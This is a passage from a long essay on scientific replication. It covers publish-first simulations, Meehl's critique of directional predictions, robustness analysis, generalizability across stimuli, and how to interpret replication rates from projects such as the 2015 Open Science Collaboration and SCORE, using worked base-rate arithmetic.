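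In the publish-first community, only about 51% of published findings would replicate. Its literature would look as bad as some that caused alarm in the 2010s, yet 96% of the interesting findings it has confirmed are true. A field's replication rate describes what the field publishes, which can differ greatly from what its members believe if they wait for a replication before believing a finding.

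Publishing first saves even more when a good theory guides the search. If researchers test only the 16 experiments in the part of the grid that contains all the real effects, nearly half of their first studies are positive. Replicating all of those before publication takes almost 40% more studies in total than publishing first. By the same arithmetic, about 95% of the positive findings are true before anyone repeats them, so a theory this good can greatly reduce the need for replication.

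The advantage of publishing first also remained when Lewandowsky and Oberauer simulated p-hacking by raising the false positive rate to 20%, but both communities then confirmed more false findings. If the replications have the same inflated rate and power is still 80%, nearly two in five findings that replicate are false. Replication filters out chance findings much less well when the replicators p-hack too.

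De Winter and Happee had made a similar claim in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* (2013). In their simulation, researchers published only results that differed significantly from the average of earlier ones. The findings alternated and replicated poorly, but the community needed fewer publications to reach an accurate average. Both conclusions assume that other scientists will correct errors.

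### What the efficient community leaves out

That assumption is doubtful. According to *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* (2024), replications are very rare, at least in the behavioural sciences. If nobody replicates the interesting findings, 61% of the publish-first community's literature is true, but the community can't tell which findings to trust.

The simulation also stops after one round of replications, so nobody builds on a false finding. In the table above, publishing first saves between ten and eleven studies but leaves about four more false findings in the literature. If each of these led other researchers to waste three studies, the saving would be gone. However, the community has ignored most of these findings, so they may mislead few researchers.

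Psychologists and statisticians debated this question in *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues, 2021), after a report that honeybees can do arithmetic. Richard Shiffrin argued for lenient standards for publishing unlikely results, because scientists ignore most papers and follow up the few that matter. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied that a published claim is almost impossible to dislodge, and that a literature full of false claims makes it hard to see which claims are worth following up. Joachim Vandekerckhove doubted that scientists ignore the other papers, because a paper with no published follow-up may have had several failed replications that nobody reported.

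Vandekerckhove's point is more damaging for the publish-first community, because that community can correct itself only if failed replications become public. Lewandowsky and Oberauer share some of these worries, and note that even retracted articles continue to influence readers. They propose that journals publish new findings provisionally, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citations and press coverage, and invite other laboratories to replicate them. If a replication succeeded, the replicators would become co-authors of the permanent version. If it failed, the journal would withdraw the paper and publicly credit the replicators. If no one tried to replicate the paper, it would become permanent with a note to that effect. This system would reward replicators and warn readers, but psychologists do not currently publish this way.

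In the simulation, interesting findings are as likely to be true as any others, but real readers are often interested in surprises, and surprising hypotheses are more often false. If only one in 100 of the hypotheses behind interesting findings were true, a finding that had replicated once would still have a 28% chance of being false. The community would have to replicate such findings at least twice.

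*Publish or Perish* (Mancoridis, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) simulated ten scientists trying to learn the success rates of 30 options over 15 generations, with journals publishing a fifth of their reports. The more the journals favoured surprising or positive reports, the less accurate the published record became. This is a reason not to choose what to publish by how interesting it is, but interest can still guide what to replicate, since surprising findings that many people will rely on need checking most.

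### Deciding whether a replication is worth its cost

Davis-Stober et al. argue that how to divide effort depends on what scientists want from the literature, and they describe two extreme attitudes. A scientist who treats the literature as a "Book of Truths" expects each published claim to be a fact that outsiders can rely on, and will devote a lot of resources to making sure it is. One who treats it as a "Book of Conversations" expects an accurate record of what researchers tried and thought, and accepts that some of the results will not replicate.

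Large trials that follow nearly the same protocol in many places are worth their cost for a vaccine meant for billions of people, because an error could harm many of them and conflicting reports could make the public distrust the vaccine. An early experiment on memory may only need to help other psychologists decide what to try next, so an elaborate direct replication would not be worth the money.

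The purpose also matters within pure research. Someone developing a theory needs to know which phenomena are stable and how widely they occur, which requires both direct and conceptual replications. Someone testing a theory that makes several predictions may learn more by testing a second prediction than by repeating the test of the first. But if the theory is weak and its predictions depend on arbitrary extra assumptions, a successful prediction provides little support for it, even if the researchers registered the prediction in advance.

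Davis-Stober et al. recommend that replicators state four things when they publish: which practical values are at stake, such as preventing harm; whether the results will serve to develop or to test a theory; which attitude they take to the claim; and whether their design fits their answers. They call a replication decision sound if it matches the researcher's values and attitude. Stating these things makes disagreements easier to understand but does not determine how to spend a budget. Two teams could both make sound decisions in this sense even if one learned ten times as much for the same money. Comparing them would also require estimates of the base rate, the power and the chance of a shared error.

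### The minimum viable experiment

Devezer and Buzbas start from the experiment instead of the researcher's aims. They argue that a replication can be used to judge whether a claim is true only if the original experiment is "replication-ready", and they believe most are not. Researchers usually do not know which details of a procedure produce the result, so a failed replication is as hard to interpret as the failure to replicate the underwater memory experiment.

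A minimum viable experiment includes only the features its result depends on. It specifies the background knowledge, the statistical model, the methods and the structure of the data. Researchers have to report all of these in enough detail for others to copy them.

One example is a Roman gambler who wants a fair game of "heads or ships", named after the two sides of a Roman coin. The gambler may start by believing that only Roman coins are fair. Trying coins from other places shows that material and weight make no difference, so the gambler needs to keep only the requirement that the coin be symmetrical. A practised tosser can make the coin land on ships every time, so the tosses must also be independent. The gambler must also keep the rule for when to stop tossing, because a person who tosses 100 times and one who stops when the evidence seems sufficient may reach different conclusions about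 the same coin. The labels on the two sides do not matter, but there must be exactly two outcomes.

Michael Faraday worked in a similar way on electromagnetic induction, the production of an electric current by a changing magnetic field. He varied the direction and manner of a wire's motion and the shape of the circuit until it was clear which conditions were necessary. Only the final experiment was called "truly elementary". A failure to repeat it would have been informative, because few incidental details remained that could explain the failure.

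This standard is far too demanding as a rule for deciding what to replicate. Researchers would have to explore an effect thoroughly before they could justify a replication, and by then they would have little left to learn from one. Devezer and Buzbas largely accept this, calling the minimum viable experiment an unattainable ideal. They also allow that replications can add evidence gradually without being decisive. The repeat of the work on *Helicobacter pylori* did this, although nobody had first reduced the original study to its essentials.

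They advise spending more effort on varying experiments systematically and less on isolated attempts to repeat them. One design they discuss, the microreplication, partly avoids the choice between repeating and searching. Researchers copy a condition from an earlier experiment as the control in a new one and change something in the other conditions. In the memory-drug experiment, the assistants could read the list to half of the volunteers, as before, and play the other half a recording at a fixed speed. If the drug group recalled more words only when the assistants read the list, a single study would have replicated the original difference and given good reason to suspect that the assistants' reading caused it.

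## A replicable effect and a true explanation

Suppose the assistants play every volunteer the same recording, and the drug group still recalls more words in every laboratory. The effect is real, but the laboratories don't yet know why it occurs. The drug might speed up memory storage, as the first laboratory believed, or it might only keep people alert while they listen. When two explanations predict the same effect equally well, each successful replication supports both equally. This is a problem for premise 5 of the argument, which is that replicable effects lead to true explanations.

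### Two explanations of one correlation

Suppose, as an illustration, that surveys keep finding a correlation of 0.3 between how long people sleep and how many words they recall. One explanation is that sleep improves memory, so each extra standard deviation of sleep adds 0.3 standard deviations to recall. Another is that sleep has no effect on memory, but stress shortens sleep and also makes people forgetful. If stress has a correlation of −0.55 with both sleep and recall, and nothing else links the two, the correlation between them is

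(−0.55) × (−0.55) ≈ 0.3.

If the scores follow normal distributions, every possible set of survey results is equally probable under both explanations. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so a hundred successful surveys do not change the odds between the two explanations.

An intervention can separate them. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide which volunteers will sleep one standard deviation longer than usual. The coin has nothing to do with stress, so the two groups should start out equally stressed on average. The chances of a significant result are then:

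| Study | If sleep improves memory | If stress explains the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 200 people | 99% | 99% |
| Experiment with 200 people per group | 85% | 5% |

One positive experiment favours the first explanation by 17 to 1, which no number of surveys could do. However, the experiment has to change sleep without changing stress, and sending people to bed early might also relax them.

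Surveys that measured stress could help too, because the second explanation implies that sleep and recall are unrelated among equally stressed people. But researchers would have to think of stress first, and then measure it well. If a questionnaire captures only 70% of the variation in stress, a correlation of about 0.11 between sleep and recall remains after researchers adjust for the questionnaire scores. Large surveys would reproduce that correlation nearly every time, and it would look like an effect of sleep. A randomised experiment works even if nobody has guessed the third factor.

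### Predictions that a worthless theory would pass

Experiments test a theory only through its predictions, and many psychological theories predict merely that one group will score higher than another. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, Meehl (1967) argued that this test is very easy to pass, and that better experiments make it easier.

Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, argues that the null hypothesis of exactly no difference is almost always false in psychology. Any trait depends on many correlated genetic and social causes, so two groups of people will nearly always differ at least slightly. He illustrates this with a survey of 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors, in which 92% of 990 pairs of variables had a statistically significant relationship. For example, 83% of Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, compared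 with 68% of Lutherans. These relationships were stable facts about the students rather than false positives, and another survey of that size would presumably have found most of them again.

Meehl imagines drawing a theory from one urn and an experiment from another, and pretending that the theory predicts which group will score higher. If the groups always differ and the sample is large enough to reveal any difference, the prediction comes true half the time. He compares this to a meteorologist who correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

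A worthless theory has a somewhat lower chance of success in smaller studies. Meehl worked out an example in which unrelated traits have an average correlation of 0.30 and researchers compare two groups of 37 people. The theory then succeeds about one time in three, rather than the 5% of the time that readers usually assume.

If a true theory always predicts the right direction and a worthless one does so half the time, a successful prediction only doubles the odds that the theory is true. Direct replications can't improve on this, because a prediction with the right direction will succeed in every sufficiently large repetition, whether or not the theory is true. Ten different successful predictions would be better evidence, since a worthless theory would get all ten right only once in 1,024 tries if they were independent. But predictions often aren't independent. Meehl notes that the scales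 of one widely used personality test nearly all correlate positively with one another, so a theorist who guessed "positive" every time would do very well.

In physics, by contrast, theories usually predict a number, and more precise measurement makes a lucky match less likely. To see the difference, suppose a worthless theory concerns two variables whose true correlation is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. The table shows the theory's chance of passing two kinds of test. It passes the first if the correlation is significantly above zero, and the second if the correlation does not differ significantly from 0.30.

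| People in the study | Prediction: positive | Prediction: 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 4% |

With a sample of 100 people, predicting the number correctly is no harder than predicting the direction. With 10,000, a replicated success still supports the directional theory only weakly, but it supports the numerical theory fairly strongly.

Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answer Meehl with a "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide in advance how close to the prediction a result must be. More data then make the test stricter, as in physics. But researchers have to justify the margin they choose, and few theories of personality or social behaviour are detailed enough to supply one.

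The argument is also weaker for randomised experiments. In 1967 Meehl thought that almost any treatment would slightly affect people's attention or arousal, but he expected these differences to be smaller than those between existing groups, and the 1990 paper exempts most pure experiments. The large ego-depletion projects support this caution, since the effects they estimated were so small that an experiment of ordinary size would usually miss them. A worthless theory is therefore much less than 50% likely to pass a typical experiment, though its chance would grow if psychologists tested tens of thousands of people at a time.

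### Instruments that scientists adjust to fit the theory

Even an exact prediction is a poor test if scientists have adjusted their instruments until they agree with the theory. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1992 that mature laboratory sciences are stable partly because of this kind of adjustment, which he called self-vindication. When an experiment gives an unexpected result, scientists can change the theory, the apparatus, their account of how the apparatus works, or the analysis of the data. Over time, these changes produce what Hacking called "a curious tailor-made fit between our ideas, our apparatus, and our observations" (quoted in *Did Hacking Convert?*).

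Thermometers illustrate how a false conclusion can replicate. Suppose a maker marks the level of the mercury in ice water and in boiling water, then divides the tube between the marks into 100 equal parts. Any laboratory that uses this thermometer to test whether mercury expands evenly with temperature will find that it does, but only because the maker assumed this when marking the tube. Laboratories that use alcohol thermometers marked the same way will find just as reliably that alcohol expands evenly. Yet the two thermometers disagree by several degrees in the middle of the scale, so at least one of these conclusions must be false.

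*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) extends this worry to whole fields. As researchers come to share methods, data and training, their results agree more often, and they may take this agreement as a sign of truth when it comes from having copied one another's laboratory conditions. The paper cites Bruno Latour's account of Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine, which Pasteur demonstrated only on farms that could keep conditions as clean as the laboratory's. A technology such as a vaccine is useful even if it works only under known conditions, but this limitation is more serious for a claim that is supposed to hold everywhere.

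Scientific realists, who think that successful theories are at least approximately true, can accept that scientists make these adjustments. They reply that adjusting a theory to fit certain results explains why it fits those results, but not why it also predicts new ones. The thermometers also show that scientists cannot make everything fit, because no evenly spaced marks will make mercury and alcohol agree. This reply is strong when a theory succeeds with instruments that nobody designed around it, but it does not support a theory whose only successes come from repeating the experiments on which it was built.

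Hacking was also a realist, but about entities such as electrons. His slogan was "if you can spray them, then they are real". *Did Hacking Convert?* examines whether this realism is compatible with self-vindication. The two seem compatible, because physicists can have good reason to believe in the electrons they use as tools while doubting their current theory of electrons.

Newtonian mechanics is a harder case for the realist, because it made precise predictions about things nobody had yet seen. In 1846 astronomers used it to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and found Neptune within about one degree of that position. The theory's successes still replicate. For an airliner in flight, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by less than one part in a trillion. But Newton's theory also implies that gravity acts instantly at any distance and that time passes at the same rate for everyone,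 and according to relativity neither is true. Astronomers also had replicable evidence against the theory, since the orbit of Mercury turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than it predicts, a difference Einstein explained in 1915.

Realists usually answer that Newton's theory is approximately true. Newton's equations give nearly the same results as relativity at low speeds and in weak gravity, so their success was no accident. This is convincing for the equations, but less so for Newton's picture of space, time and force, which physicists have replaced rather than refined. Most experiments could not distinguish the two theories, just as surveys cannot show whether sleep or stress explains the correlation with memory. Two centuries of successful replications showed that the equations worked at everyday speeds, which is enough for an engineer who only needs a useful model, but did not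 show that they fail near the speed of light.

### One list of words

In psychology, the gap between a replicated effect and the claim based on it often has a more ordinary cause. Tal Yarkoni argues that the field has a "generalizability crisis" because researchers make claims about memory or self-control in general from data on particular words, pictures and tasks. The usual statistical analysis treats the volunteers as a sample from a larger population but doesn't do the same for the words. A significant result therefore supports a claim about other people who see the same words, but not necessarily about other words.

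Suppose that the memory drug helps with some word lists and hurts with others. Its average effect over all lists is zero, with a standard deviation between lists of 0.3. About half of all lists will then show an effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. If a laboratory chooses one of these lists and shares it, replications with 1,000 people per group will succeed at least 99% of the time. Adding volunteers only makes the estimate for that list more precise, whereas using 20 lists would reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of lists from 0.3 to about 0.07.

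In a similar case from memory research, Alan Baddeley and colleagues found that people recalled words that are quick to say better than words that take longer, even when the words were matched in other respects. According to *Phonological similarity in the serial recall task hinders item recall*, researchers have replicated this many times with the original words, but every attempt with new words chosen by the same rules has failed. Psychologists had used the effect to support the theory that memories fade within seconds unless people silently rehearse them. The original short and long words must differ in some way that affects recall, but apparently not just in how long they take to say.

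Yarkoni's main example was verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later. A large project had replicated the effect in many laboratories, but they all used the same video of a robbery. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes a computer model in which the effect depends partly on how similar the target is to the other faces. The model also suggests that tests with only one trial per person are noisy, because individual items differ. The paper concludes that it is too early to argue about whether verbal overshadowing simply exists.

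*There is no generalizability crisis* (Lakens, Tunç and Tunç, 2022) rejects Yarkoni's diagnosis. It argues that scientists have two established ways of judging whether a claim generalises, one based on trying to refute it and the other on accumulating support, and that Yarkoni replaces both with a "neo-operationalism" that ties concepts too closely to the procedures for measuring them. Nobody can sample from the set of all possible ways to measure self-control, because nobody can define that set, and the concept is more than any list of measures.

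This objection is persuasive for abstract concepts such as self-control, but less so for words or faces, which researchers can sample in large numbers. The word-length case partly supports both sides. Scientists did discover the problem by trying to extend the claim, as Lakens and colleagues would expect, but only when they changed the words, after many successful replications with the old ones.

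### Ruling out rival explanations

Philosophers call a result robust when it holds up in many conceptual replications with different words, tasks or methods. Robustness analysis is the study of what does and doesn't affect the result. Philosophers disagree about what kind of variety among the replications makes robustness good evidence.

The biologist Richard Levins introduced the idea in 1966 for mathematical models in ecology, all of which simplify nature in some false way. If models with different simplifications lead to the same result, Levins wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt made this more precise by requiring that the methods fail independently. He also warned of "illusory robustness", which occurs when scientists wrongly assume that their methods are independent.

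Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, objects that the methods in some of the best examples are not independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains in water jiggling under a microscope. He then saw the same motion in pollen of other shapes and in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments used much of the same equipment and procedure, so a flaw in one would often have been a flaw in the others. The experiment with minerals was still valuable because it ruled out the idea that the motion came from something alive in the pollen.

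Schupbach therefore proposes that a new test adds useful variety if the favoured explanation predicts success and some remaining rival predicts failure. Suppose, with made-up probabilities, that there are three explanations of the motion, and each gives a 95% chance of seeing it where the explanation implies motion and a 5% chance elsewhere.

| Explanation | After seeing pollen move | After seeing mineral dust move | After preventing currents and evaporation |
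|---|---|---|---|
| Something alive in the pollen | 60% | 7% | 21% |
| Currents or evaporation | 30% | 70% | 11% |
| Collisions with molecules | 10% | 23% | 68% |

Watching more pollen in the same dish would not have changed the first column, because all three explanations predict that the pollen will move. The second and third tests make the molecular explanation more probable, even though they use the same microscope.

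The calculation covers only explanations that somebody has thought of. A fourth explanation that also predicted motion in every test would gain as much support as the molecular one. Physicists trusted the molecular explanation partly because it also passed numerical tests. In 1913 Jean Perrin pointed out that thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, roughly agreed. This agreement would be hard to explain if molecules did not exist.

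Robustness analysis can also expose an error. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures that biologists named mesosomes. These appeared repeatedly when biologists prepared their samples in certain ways but not when they used other methods, so biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) similarly stress that it can be valuable to learn that a model's result is not robust.

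Agreement among models is harder to interpret than agreement among experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for Brownian motion but doubts that it works for most models. Moving molecules can cause dust to move, but the real success of an intervention can't by itself explain why several computer models of an epidemic all imply that it will eradicate the disease. The explanation also has to assume that the models are good enough to reveal whether the intervention works, and Harris argues that this assumption fails for Schupbach's purposes when the models contradict one another about how the disease spreads. Lehtinen argues more hopefully that agreement among models can strengthen indirect links between a result and the evidence, though without making the result highly probable. It seems safest to treat such agreement as showing that a result does not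 depend on the assumptions that the modellers varied.

### When a conceptual replication fails

Failed conceptual replications are hard to interpret because a prediction never follows from a theory alone. Meehl argued in 1990 that it also depends on auxiliary theories, on other things being equal, and on the experimenters having done what they intended. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these other assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which.

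Meehl gives the example of a theory about how introverts and extraverts seek company under stress. To test it, researchers try to make students anxious by falsely telling them that they have failed an exam. They then ask the students to tell stories about pictures, and score the stories for signs that the students want company. The test assumes that the false grade makes students anxious, but a top student might not believe it or might become angry instead, and a weak student might be used to failing. It also assumes that the stories are a good measure of wanting company, which they might not be. Each of these assumptions is about as doubtful as the theory itself.

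Suppose the theory has a 50% chance of being true, and the test relies on four further assumptions, each with an independent 80% chance. The prediction always succeeds if the theory and all four assumptions are true, and otherwise succeeds half the time, as in Meehl's urns. A failure then lowers the probability of the theory only to 37%, and a success raises it only to 58%. If the researchers were certain of the four assumptions, a failure would refute the theory and a success would raise its probability to 67%.

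Researchers can easily exploit this uncertainty by counting every success as support for the theory and blaming every failure on an assumption. Meehl describes an ambitious psychologist who spends a career explaining away each failure and building the next experiment on the explanation, without ever really testing the theory. A better response to a failure is to check the doubtful assumption separately, for example by measuring whether the false grade made the students anxious.

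Scientists are sometimes right to blame an assumption instead of the theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they searched for another unknown planet, near the Sun, which they named Vulcan. They never found it, because this time Newton's theory was wrong.

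## What the replication crisis shows about truth

Premise 6 of the argument is that measured replication rates show science converging on the truth. Since 2015, people have more often argued that low replication rates show much of the published literature is false. Both arguments require estimating the share of true claims from a replication rate, which depends on several numbers that nobody has measured well.

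### The large replication projects

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published the most influential estimate of replicability in 2015. They repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Ninety-seven of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only 35 of those effects (36%) were significant again. On average, the effects in the repeated studies were about half as large as the original ones.

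Colin Camerer and colleagues got higher rates in two smaller projects. In 2016 they repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, and 11 (61%) succeeded. In 2018 they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 (62%) succeeded, although the effects were again only half as large on average as in the original studies. A Bayesian analysis of the 2018 results estimated that 67% of the original findings were true, and that the true effects were 71% as large as the original papers reported. The smaller average effect therefore seems to reflect both false findings and exaggerated true ones.

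In 2021 Timothy Errington and colleagues reported on 50 repeated experiments from 23 papers in preclinical cancer biology, which studies cells and animals. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) notes that the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. On a combination of five criteria, 40% of 97 positive effects replicated, compared with 80% of 15 null effects. Null effects are easier to replicate because an experiment too insensitive to detect anything will reproduce them. The 28% replication rate in *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* may be the lowest among recent projects.

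The largest project so far is SCORE, which the US military research agency DARPA funded to develop automated ways of judging how far a published claim can be trusted. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports its replication results. The team drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals, covering 2009 to 2018, and made 1,500 of them available for replication. Research teams started work on 198 and finished 164. They chose studies that they had the skills, time and money to repeat, so this last stage was not random.

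SCORE took more precautions than most earlier projects. Teams used the original materials where they could, registered their plans in advance and had them reviewed, often by one of the original researchers. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. About half of the replications collected new data, and the others used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed.

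The replications reproduced the original pattern at a significant level for 55% of the 274 claims, or 49% of papers if each paper counts once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but with only 13 to 58 papers per discipline, chance could easily explain the differences.

For another 24 claims, or 9%, the replication result was significant in the opposite direction. If none of the 274 effects existed, chance would produce only about seven such results. Some of the failures therefore probably reflect real differences between the original study and its replication, such as the country or decade, or a flaw in one of the two studies.

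### Choosing what counts as success

Most of these figures count a replication as successful if its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (2025) found 50 criteria and measures in the literature. The SCORE team applied 13 of them and got success rates from 29% to 75%. The table shows seven of the 13.

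| A replication succeeds if | Papers that succeed |
|---|---|
| the average of both studies is significant | 75% |
| it does not rule out an effect that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 69% |
| its estimate lies in a range that allows for chance errors in both studies | 51% |
| it is significant in the same direction | 49% |
| its estimate lies in the original's 95% confidence interval | 39% |
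| its data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 35% |
| the original estimate lies in the replication's 95% confidence interval | 29% |

The criterion with the lowest success rate counts some good replications as failures. If two unbiased studies of the same size measure the same effect, the original estimate will still fall outside the replication's 95% confidence interval 17% of the time, because both estimates vary by chance. If the replication is four times as large, its interval is half as wide, and the failure rate rises to 38%. With a large enough replication, nearly every original estimate would fall outside the interval.

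The criterion with the highest rate has the opposite fault. It averages the replication with an original study that researchers selected because it was significant, so the average is biased. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) calculates how the criteria perform with sample sizes typical of SCORE. In the worst case, with a relatively small replication, the average was significant 73% of the time when there was no true effect.

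Using a range that allows for chance errors in both studies seems to avoid both problems, but the range can be very wide. Suppose an original study of 97 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 556 people finds 0.04. The replication alone would not be convincing evidence that the effect exists, yet it counts as a success because the original estimate was imprecise.

Even the usual criterion is unreliable for small effects. If the true correlation is 0.1, a replication with SCORE's median sample of 556 people has only about a 65% chance of a significant result. SCORE's figure of 99.6% was the power to detect the originally reported effect, which was usually too large. Van Aert and colleagues conclude that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for any verdict. Of the criteria they tested, they recommend only a test of whether the two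 effects are nearly equal, and only if both studies have more than about 2,000 participants.

They suggest estimating the size of each effect instead. They could do this for 225 of the SCORE claims by combining each original study with its replication and correcting for the selection of significant results. By their preferred method, 73% of the combined effects were significantly different from zero, compared with 59% of the replications alone. They also used a method with only four possible correlations for each claim, which they could apply to 211 claims.

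| True correlation | Average probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 15% |

For almost a quarter of the claims, and more than a third of those in psychology, none of the four values reached a probability of 75%. The method also assumes that the original study and the replication measured the same effect, and the 24 reversed results make that doubtful for some claims. Still, the table suggests that many effects in the literature are small and exaggerated, not that half of them are absent.

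None of these criteria can detect a shared error. Alongi and colleagues object that comparing two estimates doesn't reveal whether the studies found the same real effect or made the same mistake, and they propose estimating the effect that underlies both. In one of their examples, a precise study finds an effect of 1.0 and a noisy study finds −0.11. In another, two noisy studies find 0.79 and 0.39. The first two results conflict and the last two agree, but the probability that the underlying effect is larger than 0.1 is about 80% in both examples. This is a good reason to estimate the effect rather than judge whether a replication succeeded, but the estimate can't reveal a shared error either. If every laboratory reads the word list slowly to the drug group, the estimate will include the effect of the slow reading.

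Because there are many criteria for replication success, replicators can also choose the one that gives the most striking rate. Villaseñor and Nax (2026) compared 31 replication projects in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* and found no overall improvement over time. They also found signs that projects selectively report extreme rates on one common criterion, whether the confidence intervals of the original study and the replication overlap. If so, publication bias also affects the literature on replication.

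### What rate should a healthy field have?

Suppose that everyone agrees to count significant results in the same direction. The expected replication rate of a field then depends on its base rate, its power and its false positive rate. Bayes's rule gives the share of positive findings that are true:

t = base rate × power / [base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate].

True findings replicate as often as the power of the replications allows, and false ones replicate at the false positive rate, so

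expected replication rate = t × power of replications + (1 − t) × false positive rate.

The following table applies these formulas to two imaginary fields that each test 1,000 hypotheses. The false positive rate is 5%, and replications have the same power as original studies.

| | Bold field | Cautious field |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 50% |
| Power | 80% | 50% |
| True positive findings | 80 | 250 |
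| False positive findings | 45 | 25 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 64% | 91% |
| Expected replication rate | 53% | 46% |

A far larger share of published findings are true in the cautious field than in the bold one, but its replication rate is lower because its studies are so small that half of all attempts to repeat a true finding fail. Of the findings that fail to replicate in the cautious field, 84% are true, compared with 27% in the bold field. Discarding every finding that failed once would therefore do much more damage in the cautious field, and ranking the two fields by replication rate would wrongly put the bold field first.

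Larger replications would correct the ranking. If every replication had 99% power, the expected rates would be 65% and 90%, close to the true shares of 64% and 91%. The best defence of premise 6 is that when replications are powerful enough and no shared error interferes, a field's replication rate is roughly the share of its positive findings that are true.

To apply this to SCORE, one can turn the formula around:

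share true = (replication rate − false positive rate) / (power of replications − false positive rate).

When there is no real effect, a replication has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant one in a particular direction. What the replications show about truth then depends on how much power they really had. The original studies probably exaggerated their effects, which would leave the replications with less power than calculated.

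| Average power to detect the true effects | Share of the 274 claims that are true |
|---|---|
| 99% | 55% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 60% | 91% |

The same measured rate could therefore come from a literature in which barely more than half of the findings are true or from one in which almost all are. "True" here means only that the difference exists in the replicators' design, so a difference caused by slow reading counts as a true effect of the drug in the formula.

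### Is the crisis a base-rate fallacy?

The philosopher Alexander Bird argues that low replication rates in social psychology and clinical medicine are compatible with good science. If a field has no well-supported theory to guide it, most of its hypotheses will be false, so even careful experiments will produce many false positives, as in the bold field. Bird says that people who are shocked when these findings fail to replicate have committed the base-rate fallacy. They know that a test is wrong only 5% of the time when there is no effect, but they overlook how often there is an effect.

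Bengt Autzen replied that Bird's argument is incomplete and that a simple base-rate model leaves out important lessons about research methods. Bird shows what would happen if the base rate were low, but he needs separate evidence that it is low, and he says little about flexible analysis and selective publication.

Suppose that the original studies in the 2015 psychology project had 80% power and an actual false positive rate of 5%, and that the replications had the 92% average power that the project reported. A replication rate of 36% then implies that about 36% of the original findings were true. For that to be the case, the base rate of true hypotheses among those tested would have to be only one in 30.

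A field with such a low base rate would get negative results in more than 92% of its tests, but psychologists publish a much smaller share. The SCORE team counted every reported result in 200 social science papers and found that about 90% were significant. To reach that figure, researchers in a field with such a low base rate would have to leave out more than 99% of their negative results. Bird's calculation would still hold, because the omission would not change the share of positive findings that are true. But leaving out nearly all negative results is not good scientific practice.

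Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) provide some direct evidence on base rates. They compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, 44% positive results would imply a base rate of about one half. This estimate is rough, because researchers may choose different hypotheses for registered reports and many of these reports were themselves replications, but it is much higher than one in 30.

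Low base rates are more plausible in fields that search through many possibilities, such as early studies of genes and disease. They probably explain part of the low replication rate in psychology, but it is hard to explain all of it without also assuming small samples, flexible analysis or exaggerated effects.

### A model with less powerful replications

Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, argue that a moderately low base rate and low power in the replications together predict the 2015 result, even if the original research was not at fault.

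The 2015 project chose its sample sizes to detect the effects the original papers had reported. But a study that reached significance through luck usually overestimates its effect, so a replication planned around that estimate will be too small. Almudevar and Almudevar tried to correct each original estimate for this overestimation. They concluded that the average replication had a 47% chance of missing the effect, not the 8% the project had calculated.

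They then assume a base rate of 25%, and 90% power in the original studies, which makes 86% of the positive findings true. The expected replication rate is

0.857 × 0.532 + 0.143 × 0.05 = 46%.

This is higher than the observed 36% but just inside its 95% confidence interval of 27% to 46.5%. With the power the 2015 project claimed, the same base rate would predict 80%.

The model fits better when Almudevar and Almudevar separate simple effects from interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. In the 2015 project, 23 of 49 simple effects replicated (47%), but only 8 of 37 interactions did (22%). They suggest that interactions have a lower base rate because an experiment with several factors has many possible interactions. A base rate of 5% for interactions gives an expected replication rate of 28%.

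The point about power is sound, and van Aert and colleagues found the same problem in SCORE. The rest of the argument is weaker. Almudevar and Almudevar took the base rate of 25% from an earlier project, Many Labs, which tested each of 13 psychological effects in about 36 samples and replicated 11 of them. Eleven successes out of 13 are compatible with a base rate from about 6% to 74%, and the 13 effects were not a random sample. The base rate of 5% for interactions is a conjecture.

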